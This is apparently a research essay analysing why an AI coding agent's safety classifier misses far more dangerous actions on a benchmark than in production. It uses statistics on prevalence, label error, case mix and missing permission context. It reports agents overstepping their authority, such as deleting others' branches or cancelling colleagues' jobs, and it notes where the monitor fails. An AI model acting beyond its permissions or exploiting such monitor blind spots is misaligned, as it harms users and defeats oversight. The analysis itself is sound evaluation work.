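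Suppose a classifier has Anthropic's FNR of 17% and FPR of 0.4%, and labelers mark one benign action in 1,000 as dangerous. If 0.1% of 100,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier misses 17 of the 100 dangerous actions. Labelers also mark about 100 benign actions as dangerous, and the classifier allows nearly all of them, so these count as misses too. The apparent FNR is then about 117 out of 200, or 58%. At 56% prevalence, about 44 benign actions are mislabeled, compared with 56,000 correctly labeled dangerous ones, so the apparent FNR is still 17%.

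Even if labelers are right about 99.9% of benign actions, their errors on the rest can more than triple the measured miss rate in production, where dangerous actions are rare, while barely changing it on a benchmark with many dangerous actions. Prevalence can therefore have a large effect on a measured FNR, but this effect makes production look worse than the benchmark, which is the opposite of the gap in question.

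Anthropic avoided most of this problem because it collected 52 suspicious actions individually rather than labeling a whole stream of traffic. A few errors could still matter in such a small set. Employees sometimes deny an action for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of mind. If three of the roughly nine misses were benign actions of this kind, the true rate would be 6 out of 49, or 12%, and the gap would be wider.

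Correcting false labels on the benchmark would narrow the gap, but closing it would require an implausible number of them. About 110 of the 142 actions labeled dangerous would have to be benign to turn a true FNR of 17% into a measured 81%. Ji and colleagues report that all six disagreements in the human check of 50 labels concerned file edits. Some of these edits had no clear target. In the others, the agent changed something it was allowed to change, and the labelers disagreed about whether editing the file directly made that unsafe. Since auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, the labels behind the 70.3% FNR on reviewed actions are probably more reliable than those behind the 81%.

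Labelers can also make the opposite mistake and record a dangerous action as benign. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) works out the consequences for cancer screening, where doctors do a biopsy only if a test looks suspicious and assume that most other patients are healthy. In its example, a test misses 14% of cancers, but only a tenth of those missed cancers are ever found, so the measured FNR is 1.6%. If the share of missed cancers that are found stays the same, this bias is the same at any prevalence, because the number of cancers cancels out when the FNR is calculated.

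### Correcting for an unreliable judge

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of error, we can correct for it. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. A judge with sensitivity *se* and specificity *sp* (the shares of dangerous and benign actions that it labels correctly) will label as dangerous a share of se × π + (1 − sp) × (1 − π), where π is the true share. Solving for π gives

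π = (apparent share + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1).

To correct an FNR, a team can use the formula to estimate how many of the allowed actions and how many of the blocked actions were really dangerous, then recalculate the rate. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both groups. In the example with one false label per 1,000 benign actions, the correction recovers the true FNR of 17%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to language models that grade answers. It estimates the judge's error rates on a smaller set that humans have also labeled, and widens the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates. The judge's bias depends on the base rate. In one example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below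 75% and understates it if it is above. The paper also shows that the correction still works when the human-labeled set has a different share of correct answers from the test set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

That condition is often doubtful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, then corrected the totals using the model's estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs, though the calibration set had only 164. A judge's accuracy can vary with the mix of cases, as an action classifier's can.

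The correction also needs very precise inputs when dangerous actions are rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a judge as accurate as that GPT-5.4 setup would produce about 37 false "dangerous" labels for every correct one. Even for the much better judge in the earlier example, whose specificity is 99.9%, a small error in the team's estimate of specificity would change the result a lot. An estimate of 99.95% would give a corrected FNR of about 45% instead of 17%, and an estimate of 99.85% would give a negative number of misses. Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,000 benign actions with reliable human labels.

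*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula's denominator is the judge's Youden's J, so the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is only slightly better than chance. The formula also doesn't help when the judge finds no failures, because it then returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, with a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in an agent that handles transactions. The paper concludes that without independent human labels, a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

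### Standards that drift with frequency

So far, the judge's accuracy has not depended on how common danger is, but people's accuracy often does. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target and varied how often it was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the trials and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1%. Other researchers have since found the same effect with baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards.

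The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target raise their threshold for reporting one, so they answer "absent" more readily. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, and only one improved detection. It used occasional bursts of frequent targets, during which people learned whether each answer was right. False alarms also rose, as expected if the threshold had fallen. The newer *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people disengage when targets are rare. Under either explanation, a benchmark where more than half of the actions are dangerous should produce a lower miss rate than everyday use.

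However, some experiments have found the opposite. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes one in which Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call some of the purple ones blue. Their idea of "blue" had expanded, so they would have missed fewer blue dots. Feedback seems to matter. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, found that people who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and the results leaned slightly in the other direction.

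This matters for the prevalence explanation because auto mode's classifier gets no feedback on whether its decisions were right. If models behaved like people without feedback, the classifier might apply a narrower definition of danger when dangerous actions are frequent, and so miss more of them. That would fit the higher FNR on the benchmark. But a narrower definition should also make the classifier block fewer benign actions, and it blocked far more of them on the benchmark than in production.

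It is also unclear how such a drift would arise in a language model. People carry expectations from one case to the next, but a model with fixed weights can respond to frequency only through the text in its context. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested the effect of frequency within a prompt by having small open models pick out harmful sentences from a long list. As the harmful share of the prompt rose from 5% to 50%, Llama 3 found a larger share of the harmful sentences, so here too the miss rate was higher when harm was rarer.

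The same researchers also gave the models one sentence at a time, so the models could not see the other items. Prevalence then had little effect on the miss rate. On a dataset of toxic comments, Llama 3 caught 98.4% of the toxic ones at their natural prevalence of 11%, and 98.0% after the researchers removed enough harmless comments to make the classes equal. Its precision rose from 28% to 76%. On the other two datasets, the share it caught changed by two or three points, up in one and down in the other.

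A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for yes-or-no judgments after conversations in which most answers had been "yes" or most had been "no". The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by about 11 points when the task was to review code. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five. Even the 11-point shift is small compared with the 53-point gap between Anthropic's 17% and the 70% on reviewed benchmark actions.

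These effects should be small in auto mode. Claude Code reports each block to the agent as a tool output, and the classifier's input excludes tool outputs, so the classifier has no direct record of its past blocks. The benchmark sessions were also short, averaging two state-changing actions, so a model had little history from which to infer that danger was common. In longer sessions, Anthropic found that auto mode's block rate on planted dangerous commands stayed flat, while human testers' block rate fell from about 17% to 5%.

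### How rare danger could make production look better

Prevalence may still have affected the comparison through the people who collected Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions. Employees who see almost nothing but harmless prompts will probably overlook some dangerous ones, as the people in Wolfe's experiment did. The actions they overlook are likely to be the less conspicuous ones, which the classifier may also tend to miss. In that case, the set would lack many of the classifier's misses, and the 17% would be too low, making production look better than the benchmark.

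This is the best case for the prevalence explanation, because it predicts a gap in the right direction. But for the effect to account for the whole gap, people would have to overlook nearly the same dangerous actions as the classifier. If the true miss rate at Anthropic were 81% and employees noticed every dangerous action that the classifier would block, they could have noticed only about one in twenty of those it would allow. The effect also wouldn't explain why the classifier blocked so many more benign actions on the benchmark. And prevalence would affect the FNR only indirectly, by making the dangerous actions that reached Anthropic's test set easier to recognize than the ones that didn't.

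## Harder dangerous actions as the main explanation

A classifier's false negative rate (FNR) on a test set is an average over the kinds of dangerous action in the set, and the classifier may miss some kinds far more often than others. Most of the benchmark's dangerous actions closely resemble permitted ones, while many of the 52 in Anthropic's set were probably easier to recognize. Such a difference can produce a gap as wide as the one between 17% and 70% with the same classifier, and the experiments on auto mode suggest that it is the main cause.

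### The case-mix formula

Sort the dangerous actions in a test set into kinds, such as deleting a colleague's files or sending a password to an outside server. Then

FNR = sum over kinds k of (share of k among dangerous actions) × (FNR on k).

The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of misses, added up over every kind of dangerous action, divided by the number of dangerous actions. Prevalence does not appear in it. Changing the share of each kind among dangerous actions changes the FNR whether 1% or 99% of all actions are dangerous, unless the classifier misses every kind equally often.

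The benchmark's four task families show how the average works:

| Task | Share of dangerous actions | FNR | Share × FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact cleanup | 59.2% | 92.9% | 54.9% |
| Job cancellation | 22.5% | 53.1% | 12.0% |
| Branch cleanup | 15.5% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| Service restart | 2.8% | 75.0% | 2.1% |
| All | 100% | | 81.0% |

Suppose the first two families swapped counts, giving the benchmark 84 dangerous job cancellations and 32 dangerous artifact cleanups. The FNR would fall from 81% to about 66%, even though prevalence would stay at 56% (142 dangerous actions among 253) and the system would treat each kind of action exactly as before.

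The overall FNR always lies between the lowest and highest FNR for any single kind of dangerous action. If a classifier misses 5% of one kind and 90% of another, a test designer can get any figure between 5% and 90% by changing the proportions of the two. An FNR therefore means little unless the reader knows which dangerous actions it was measured on.

### How ambiguous actions raise prevalence and the FNR together

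A hypothetical classifier estimates the probability that each action is dangerous and blocks anything above 0.5. Its estimates are calibrated, so 40% of the actions it rates at 0.4 are dangerous. In production, it rates 99,900 actions at 0.0001 and 100 at 0.9. A benchmark designer then collects 200 ambiguous actions, which the classifier rates at 0.4, and 50 that it rates at 0.9.

| | Production | Benchmark |
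|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 10 + 90 = 100 | 80 + 45 = 125 |
| All actions | 100,000 | 250 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 50% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 10 | 80 |
| FNR | 10% | 64% |
| Benign actions blocked | 10 of 99,900 | 5 of 125 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.01% | 4% |

The 200 ambiguous actions cause both the rise in prevalence, from 0.1% to 50%, and the rise in the FNR, from 10% to 64%. They include 80 dangerous actions, which raises prevalence, and the classifier rates all 80 below its threshold, which raises the FNR. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the higher prevalence caused the higher FNR.

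Diluting the benchmark with harmless actions would bring prevalence back to 0.1% but leave the FNR at 64%, as in any pure prevalence shift.

Prevalence and the FNR can also move in opposite directions. If each of the 200 ambiguous actions had a 60% chance of being dangerous, and the classifier rated them at 60%, it would block them all. Prevalence would be 66% and the FNR would be zero, though the classifier would also block every benign action in the set.

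The classifier in this example misses the 80 dangerous actions only because it lacks the information to distinguish them from the 120 benign actions that look the same. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous actions would also block the benign ones. A high FNR on ambiguous cases therefore does not prove that a model reasons badly.

Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that ambiguity makes dangerous actions more common in real agents. They grouped the benchmark's requests by how each request identified its targets. Claude Code's agent never proposed an action outside the permitted set when the request named the target, but it did in 38% of cases when the request gave a range of ticket numbers. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure rose from 0% to 63%, and to 75% when the request also omitted the word "my".

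### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that promising new diagnostic tests often disappointed in practice because early studies included too narrow a range of patients. A study that compares very sick people with very healthy ones makes a test look more accurate than it will be for people with mild or early disease. This change in a test's error rates with the mix of patients is called the spectrum effect.

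Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simulation. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and counts as diseased if that value is above a cutoff. The test measures the trait with some error, which rarely changes the result for people far from the cutoff, but even a small error can put people close to it on the wrong side. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the cutoff.

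In one version of the simulation, the trait follows a single bell curve, which puts many people near the cutoff. In the other, the diseased and the healthy form two separate clusters. Prevalence is 20% in both versions, but the test's FNR is 15% in the first and 2% in the second. Its FPR is also higher in the first, at 5% compared with 1%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also state that sensitivity varies with prevalence, but they change prevalence by sliding the whole bell curve up or down. This changes the mix of mild and severe cases as well as the number of sick people. As more people fall ill, a larger share of the sick are far above the cutoff. A pure prevalence shift would keep that mix the same, so their claim doesn't contradict the proof that such a shift cannot change sensitivity.

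Tests for COVID-19 antibodies show the effect in real samples. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) used 856 blood samples from a population study in a German county. The researchers measured how well each sample neutralized the virus and took that as the truth. They then calculated the tests' error rates with and without the 241 samples that had intermediate values, weighting both sets of samples to represent the full study.

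| Antibody test | FNR, all samples | FNR, without borderline samples |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 6.1% | 0% |
| The researchers' own test | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| YHLO | 14.7% | 4.1% |

Sensitivity rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, and each test's false negative rate fell by more than two-thirds. Without the borderline samples, the results closely matched the figures from the tests' developers, who had probably relied on patients with confirmed and often severe infections.

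*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* reports an even larger difference. Pathologists looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in biopsies from patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique, with a DNA test as the reference. The infection was present in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambican patients, but the pathologists missed 4% of the infections in Portugal and 34% in Mozambique. Of the infections they found, 5% were mild in Portugal and 21% in Mozambique. The patients differed in other ways too, but prevalence was too similar to plausibly explain the difference in missed infections.

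### Why prevalence and sensitivity often move together

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Larger collections of studies have since linked higher prevalence to higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Auto mode showed the opposite pattern for sensitivity, with a higher FNR where dangerous actions were more common.

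These reviews can show that prevalence and error rates are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Studies with different prevalence also recruit different patients, often from different kinds of clinic. The number of healthy people in a study can't affect sensitivity directly, so some other factor must change both, such as how ill the patients are or what the doctors reading the results expect.

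Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalyzed cervical smears from 1,781 women. The disease was present in 5% of the women who came for routine screening and 62% of those who came to a referral clinic after an earlier abnormal result. In normal practice, the readers missed 30% of cases in screening and 7% in the clinic. When other pathologists reread the smears without knowing the women's histories, they missed 25% and 11%. The gap narrowed from 23 points to 14, which suggests that the readers' expectations explained some of the original gap and differences between the two groups of patients explained much of the rest.

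In that study, the FPR was higher where the FNR was lower. On the blind reading, the FPR was 8% in screening and 23% in the clinic, which nearly offset the difference in FNR, so Youden's J was almost the same in both places. Women at the clinic looked more abnormal on average, whether or not they had the disease. On the benchmark, auto mode's FNR and FPR both rose. With the same classifier, that means the dangerous actions must look more innocent and the benign ones more suspicious, which makes the two classes harder to tell apart.

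The direction of the effect also varies between medical tests. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients seeking help for the first time and in patients referred by another doctor. The disease was usually more common among the referred patients. Depending on the test, sensitivity ranged from 22 points lower to 30 points higher in first-time patients than in referred patients, with no general pattern. If prevalence itself changed sensitivity, most of the differences should be in the same direction.

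Few of these medical differences exceed 30 points, while auto mode's FNR differs by 53 points between Anthropic's set and the benchmark's reviewed actions. We should expect a larger difference here because the benchmark's designers deliberately chose difficult cases, whereas medical researchers mostly took the patients who came to them.

### Dangerous actions that depend on consent

Anthropic's tests show a strong effect of case mix. The same version of the classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks and 17% of the real overeager actions. Both sets contained only dangerous actions, so prevalence cannot explain the difference. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. If the true miss rate on overeager actions were 5.7%, a sample of 52 would contain nine or more misses less than 1% of the time.

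Many of the leaks were obfuscated but were still easier for the classifier to catch, probably because sending credentials to an unknown address is almost always wrong, whatever the user asked for. A force-push or a deletion may be what the user wanted, so the classifier has to determine how far the user's permission extends.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about what the user had consented to. In some, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later in the session. Almost every dangerous action on the benchmark raises the same difficulty, because the user does want something canceled, deleted or restarted, and the only question is whether that includes the particular object the action affects.

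Under the case-mix formula, Anthropic's set would need only a small share of actions of this kind to have an FNR of 17%. Suppose some of the 52 actions were as easy as the data leaks, with an FNR of 5.7%, and the rest were as hard as the benchmark's reviewed actions, with an FNR of 70.3%. The overall FNR would be 17% if only nine or ten were hard. Those nine or ten would produce six or seven of the nine misses, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that most misses involved consent. The real composition of the set is not public, and data leaks are an imperfect stand-in for the easier overeager actions, but the arithmetic shows that one unchanged classifier could produce both figures.

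Anthropic also distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, such as deleting a branch that the agent wrongly believes is its own. It describes its 52 actions as overeager, though some may also have been honest mistakes. The benchmark consists largely of situations that tend to lead to honest mistakes. Such mistakes are harder to catch from the command alone, because a command that deletes the wrong branch looks just like one that deletes the right one.

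Ji and colleagues describe the benchmark's authorized and unauthorized targets as "close neighbors". They suspect that the classifier relies more on the size of an operation than on whether the user authorized it. The classifier seldom blocks a command that deletes one branch belonging to somebody else, but it often blocks a command that deletes several at once. Consistent with this, the FNR was 94% for requests that named a single target and 78% for the broadest requests. They warn that part of this trend comes from a changing mix of tasks, because artifact cleanup contributes more of the dangerous actions at the broader levels. Within individual tasks, the trend was weaker and less regular.

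The difficulty seems to lie in which objects the user's permission covers, and polite or indirect wording adds little to it. The benchmark phrases requests at four levels of directness, from an explicit command to a hint that some old items "could use attention". The FNR did not rise steadily as the wording became vaguer. It was 81% for the most explicit wording, 73% at the next level and 88% for the vaguest. This seems to count against ambiguity as the explanation, but the levels mainly change how clearly the user asks for an action, and the answer key permits the same objects at all four.

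### What the classifier cannot see

On a job-cancellation task, the agent can list the jobs and look up their details. The classifier does not receive the results, so the name may be the only information it has to distinguish a permitted job from a forbidden one.

If a dangerous action and a benign one look exactly alike to a classifier, it must allow both with the same probability, a. The FNR on such pairs is a and the FPR is 1 − a, so the two add up to 100% and J is zero at any threshold. On the benchmark's reviewed actions, the two rates added up to 102%. The real inputs differed in the names of the objects, but the classifier did no better than if they had been identical.

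In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this limit by pairing dangerous tasks with safe ones that look identical to a classifier reading only text. They found that such classifiers tend to block both tasks in a pair or neither.

If the missing tool outputs were the whole problem, supplying them should fix it. Yang and colleagues tried this on recorded actions from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Qwen Code. They gave nine models the same 227 actions to judge, 143 of them outside the permitted set, and varied what the models could see. In half the conditions, they also added a short statement of the permission rules to the user's request. The table gives the FNR, pooled over the models.

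| What the model sees | Original request | Permission rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
| Current details of each object as well | 59% | 1% |

With the original requests, the extra information did not improve the overall FNR, although it lowered the FPR from 25% to 16%. It lowered the FNR for some models and raised it for others. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. Once the request included the rules, tool outputs reduced the remaining misses by more than three-quarters.

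The order matters because facts about an object help only when combined with a rule. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help the classifier unless it also knows that colleagues' jobs are off limits. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 dangerous actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output.

They also added the rules to the input of each product's own classifier. Claude Code's FNR fell from 67% to 8% and its FPR from 42% to 2%. Its J rose from about −0.09 to 0.90, slightly above the 0.83 from Anthropic's own datasets. The model, the recorded actions and their labels stayed the same, so prevalence did too. The dangerous class contained only 24 actions, but the other two products also improved. The FNR fell from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code.

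This is the strongest evidence that the benchmark's difficulty comes from missing permissions. An important limitation is that the statements came from the answer key, so the classifiers received the rules that determined the labels. The results show what a classifier can do when the user has specified everything, which real users rarely do.

More capable models didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues sent each product's recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised mistaken blocks from 23 to 134.

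### Two definitions of "dangerous"

If 132 of the 143 dangerous actions broke rules that nobody had stated, whether allowing them was an error depends on the definition of "dangerous". The two evaluations of auto mode define the word differently.

An action entered Anthropic's dataset only if someone or something flagged it, whereas the benchmark counts any change to an object outside the authorized set as an error. Deleting a colleague's forgotten log file therefore counts as much on the benchmark as deleting a shared release. Anthropic's dataset might never have included a deletion like that of the log file, because nobody would have minded it.

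Some of the labels are hard to accept as objective, although Ji and colleagues regard them that way because the key follows mechanically from the ticket number, owner and environment in the request. The broadest prompts ask the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my". A reasonable colleague could read this as covering everyone's jobs, but the key permits only the user's own.

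On the other hand, Anthropic's instructions to the classifier treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized, which is at least as strict as the key. Under those instructions, the classifier should have blocked the cancellation of a colleague's job that the user never mentioned. It should also have blocked many actions that the key permits, because the user often hadn't named the targets of those actions either. A classifier that followed the instructions exactly would have had a low FNR on the benchmark but a very high FPR.

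The labels are therefore defensible as a description of what a careful user would want, but the classifier often had no basis for making the distinction they require. Part of the measured FNR comes from this gap between what the user wrote and what the labels assume. This part is hard to separate from the difficulty of the cases, because the unstated rule makes an action both dangerous by definition and hard to recognize.

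### Later tests of the same system

Auto mode has changed since spring 2026, but later tests show a similar pattern. In the study with paid testers, which Anthropic published in August, the danger was visible in each planted command, and the command appeared to the tester as an ordinary permission prompt. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had blocked.

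The comparison with people mainly concerns attention. Most of the testers approved commands they would probably have recognized as dangerous had they read them carefully. On a benchmark task, a careful user, unlike the classifier, would often know whose job or branch an action would affect. Auto mode's advantage on planted commands may therefore not carry over to disputes about scope.

Apollo Research's attacks provide some evidence that missing information contributes to the classifier's misses. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate with these figures,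 so some of the improvement could come from the new version blocking more actions in general.

| Dangerous actions | Version of auto mode | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | Spring 2026 | 5.7% |
| Overeager actions from employees' sessions | Spring 2026 | 17% |
| Benchmark, reviewed actions | Spring 2026 | 70% |
| Planted dangerous commands | Summer 2026 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after strengthening | Summer 2026 | 12%, then 7% |
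| Benchmark rerun, reviewed actions | Autumn 2026 | 54% |

The versions differ, so the drops from 17% to 11% and from 70% to 54% do not show that auto mode improved. The safest comparisons are between tests from about the same time. In spring, the FNR ranged from 5.7% to 70% depending on the dangerous actions in the test. In the second half of the year, it ranged from 7% to 54%. The rerun included only 24 dangerous actions, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 35%, is well above the rates for planted commands and Apollo's attacks.

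Another of Anthropic's results reveals little about the classifier, although it looks even better. The firm Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden by outsiders could make Claude Code do harm, and none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, because the agents themselves nearly always ignored the instructions. The classifier had almost no dangerous actions to catch, so the test could not measure how many it would miss.

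## Splitting the gap into its parts

Most of the 64-point gap between the two miss rates comes from the classifier's higher miss rate on the benchmark actions it reviewed. The rest arises because the benchmark's 81% also counts dangerous actions that the classifier never reviewed. The exact split depends on the order of the arithmetic, but prevalence contributes nothing in any order.

### Coverage and performance

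Of the benchmark's 142 dangerous actions, 51 (36%) were unreviewed, so the system missed every one of them. The classifier reviewed the other 91 and missed 70.3%. The overall false negative rate (FNR) is the weighted average of the two:

81.0% = 36% × 100% + 64% × 70.3%.

More generally, if c is the unreviewed share of dangerous actions and r is the miss rate on the reviewed ones, then

FNR = c + (1 − c) × r.

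Anthropic's 17% figure covers only decisions that the classifier made, so its c is zero and its r is 17%. On the benchmark, c is 36% and r is 70.3%. We can divide the gap by changing c and r one at a time and seeing how much the FNR changes.

| Order | Start | After first change | End | Points from coverage (c) | Points from performance (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance first | 17% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 10.7 | 53.3 |
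| Coverage first | 17% | 46.8% | 81.0% | 29.8 | 34.2 |
| Average | | | | 20.2 | 43.8 |

Coverage adds 11 points in one order and 30 in the other because leaving an action unreviewed only does harm if the classifier would have blocked it. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions would have blocked most of those 51, while one that misses 70% would have let most of them through.

Each order applies to a different practical situation. With the classifier as it is, reviewing every action on tasks like these would gain a developer about 11 points, assuming the classifier would do as well on the 51 as on the other 91. If the developer had already brought the classifier's miss rate down to 17%, the gain would be 30 points. Neither order explains the gap better than the other, which is the usual reason for averaging them.

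A pure prevalence shift changes neither c nor r. With prevalence added as a third factor, there are six orders in which to change the factors, and in each of them the FNR does not change at the prevalence step.

The average is only as precise as Anthropic's estimated rate of 17%. If the true rate were 9%, the bottom of the confidence interval, coverage would account for 22 points and performance for 50. If it were 30%, the top of the interval, coverage would account for 18 points and performance for 33.

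Setting c to zero for Anthropic matches what the company measured but may not match its employees' sessions, which could also have contained dangerous edits that auto mode allows without review. If 36% of dangerous actions were unreviewed in ordinary use too, the whole system's miss rate in ordinary use would be 47%, and coverage would explain none of the remaining difference from the benchmark.

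### Where the method comes from

Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates. One country may have a higher rate than another because its people are older, because people of the same age die more often, or both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a formula that splits such a difference in two:

- composition part = sum over categories of (average of the two groups' rates) × (difference in the category's share)
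- rate part = sum over categories of (average of the two groups' shares) × (difference in the category's rate)

With "reviewed" and "unreviewed" as the categories, the composition part is 100% × 36 − 43.7% × 36, or about 20 points. The rate part is 82% × 53.3, or about 44 points. These match the averages in the table because averaging the two orders is algebraically equivalent to this calculation.

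Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that keeps the overlap separate. Here it assigns 30 points to coverage alone, 53 to performance alone and −19 to their interaction. The interaction is negative because the first two terms both count about 27 of the 51 unreviewed actions, which a classifier with a 17% miss rate would have blocked and one with a 70% miss rate would have missed.

Economists use a close relative of this method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which comes from two 1973 papers. It fits a regression for each group, for example of wages on education and experience. It then separates the part of the wage gap due to different characteristics from the part due to different returns to the same characteristics. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods coincide when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories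 and the regression is linear. Kitagawa's version needs only the published rates and shares, so an outsider can apply it to auto mode without seeing Anthropic's data.

The original Oaxaca-Blinder formula takes one group as the reference, which amounts to choosing an order. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that this assigns the whole joint effect to one factor or the other. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors and populations. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression, because race might strongly predict poverty even when a change in racial composition explains almost none of a change in the poverty rate. Likewise, a dangerous action that is unreviewed always gets through, but lack of review would explain none of the gap if the unreviewed share were the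 same in both datasets.

With more than two factors, the usual solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. With two factors there are only two orders, so it gives the same 20 and 44.

Averaging can hide a disagreement between the orders. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared death rates for men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. Switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers still advise analysts to report both directions.

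The sign can't flip for auto mode, because coverage contributes c × (1 − r), which is never negative, and the performance part is positive whenever the benchmark's r is higher. The size changes a lot with the order, from 17% of the gap to 47%, so the results from both orders belong next to the average.

Yang and colleagues found a real reversal when they varied what models could see. Adding tool outputs raised the miss rate from 58% to 62% when the user's request was unchanged, but lowered it from 9% to 2% when the request included the permission rules. The average of these changes is a reduction of 1.5 points, which understates how much tool outputs can matter. For job cancellations with the rules stated, tool outputs cut the miss rate from 60% to 4%, because a command often gives only a job's identifier and the owner's name appears in an earlier query result.

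### Versions for machine-learning models

Machine-learning researchers have adapted these ideas to models whose inputs don't fall into a few neat categories. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They split such a drop into three terms:

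1. Among the kinds of people common in both states, Maryland may have more of those the model finds hard.
2. People who look the same to the model may be employed at different rates in the two states.
3. Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

The second term only makes sense for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a "shared distribution", which gives the most weight to inputs that are likely in both. They estimate it by training another classifier to predict which dataset each input came from.

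Suppose Anthropic applied this to the dangerous actions that the classifier reviewed. If the classifier were the same in both evaluations, the second term would be zero, because every action has the label "dangerous" and the classifier is equally likely to allow a given input in either evaluation. The other two terms would account for the whole performance gap, including any part due to the benchmark's stricter definition of danger, because a stricter definition changes which actions are in the dangerous class. The method therefore could not separate the effect of a harder test from the effect of a stricter definition.

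Cai and colleagues note that their method can use the label in place of the inputs, which lets it diagnose prevalence shift. Whether prevalence explains any of the gap depends on the measure. The overall error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, would be 0.4% with Anthropic's published FNR and false positive rate (FPR) and an invented prevalence of 0.1%. On the benchmark's reviewed actions, it was 54% (86 of 160). Averaged over both orders of changing prevalence and the FNR and FPR, prevalence accounts for about 16 points of this 53-point gap. It accounts for none of the gap in the FNR.

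Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values directly. Their "players" are the separate mechanisms that generate the data, such as how often a disease occurs and how it produces symptoms. For each combination of mechanisms, they reweight the original data to estimate how the model would perform if only those had changed. They make three main assumptions:

- The analyst knows which variables cause which, and has observed all of them.
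- The mechanisms change independently of each other.
- Anything that can occur in the new data can also occur in the old.

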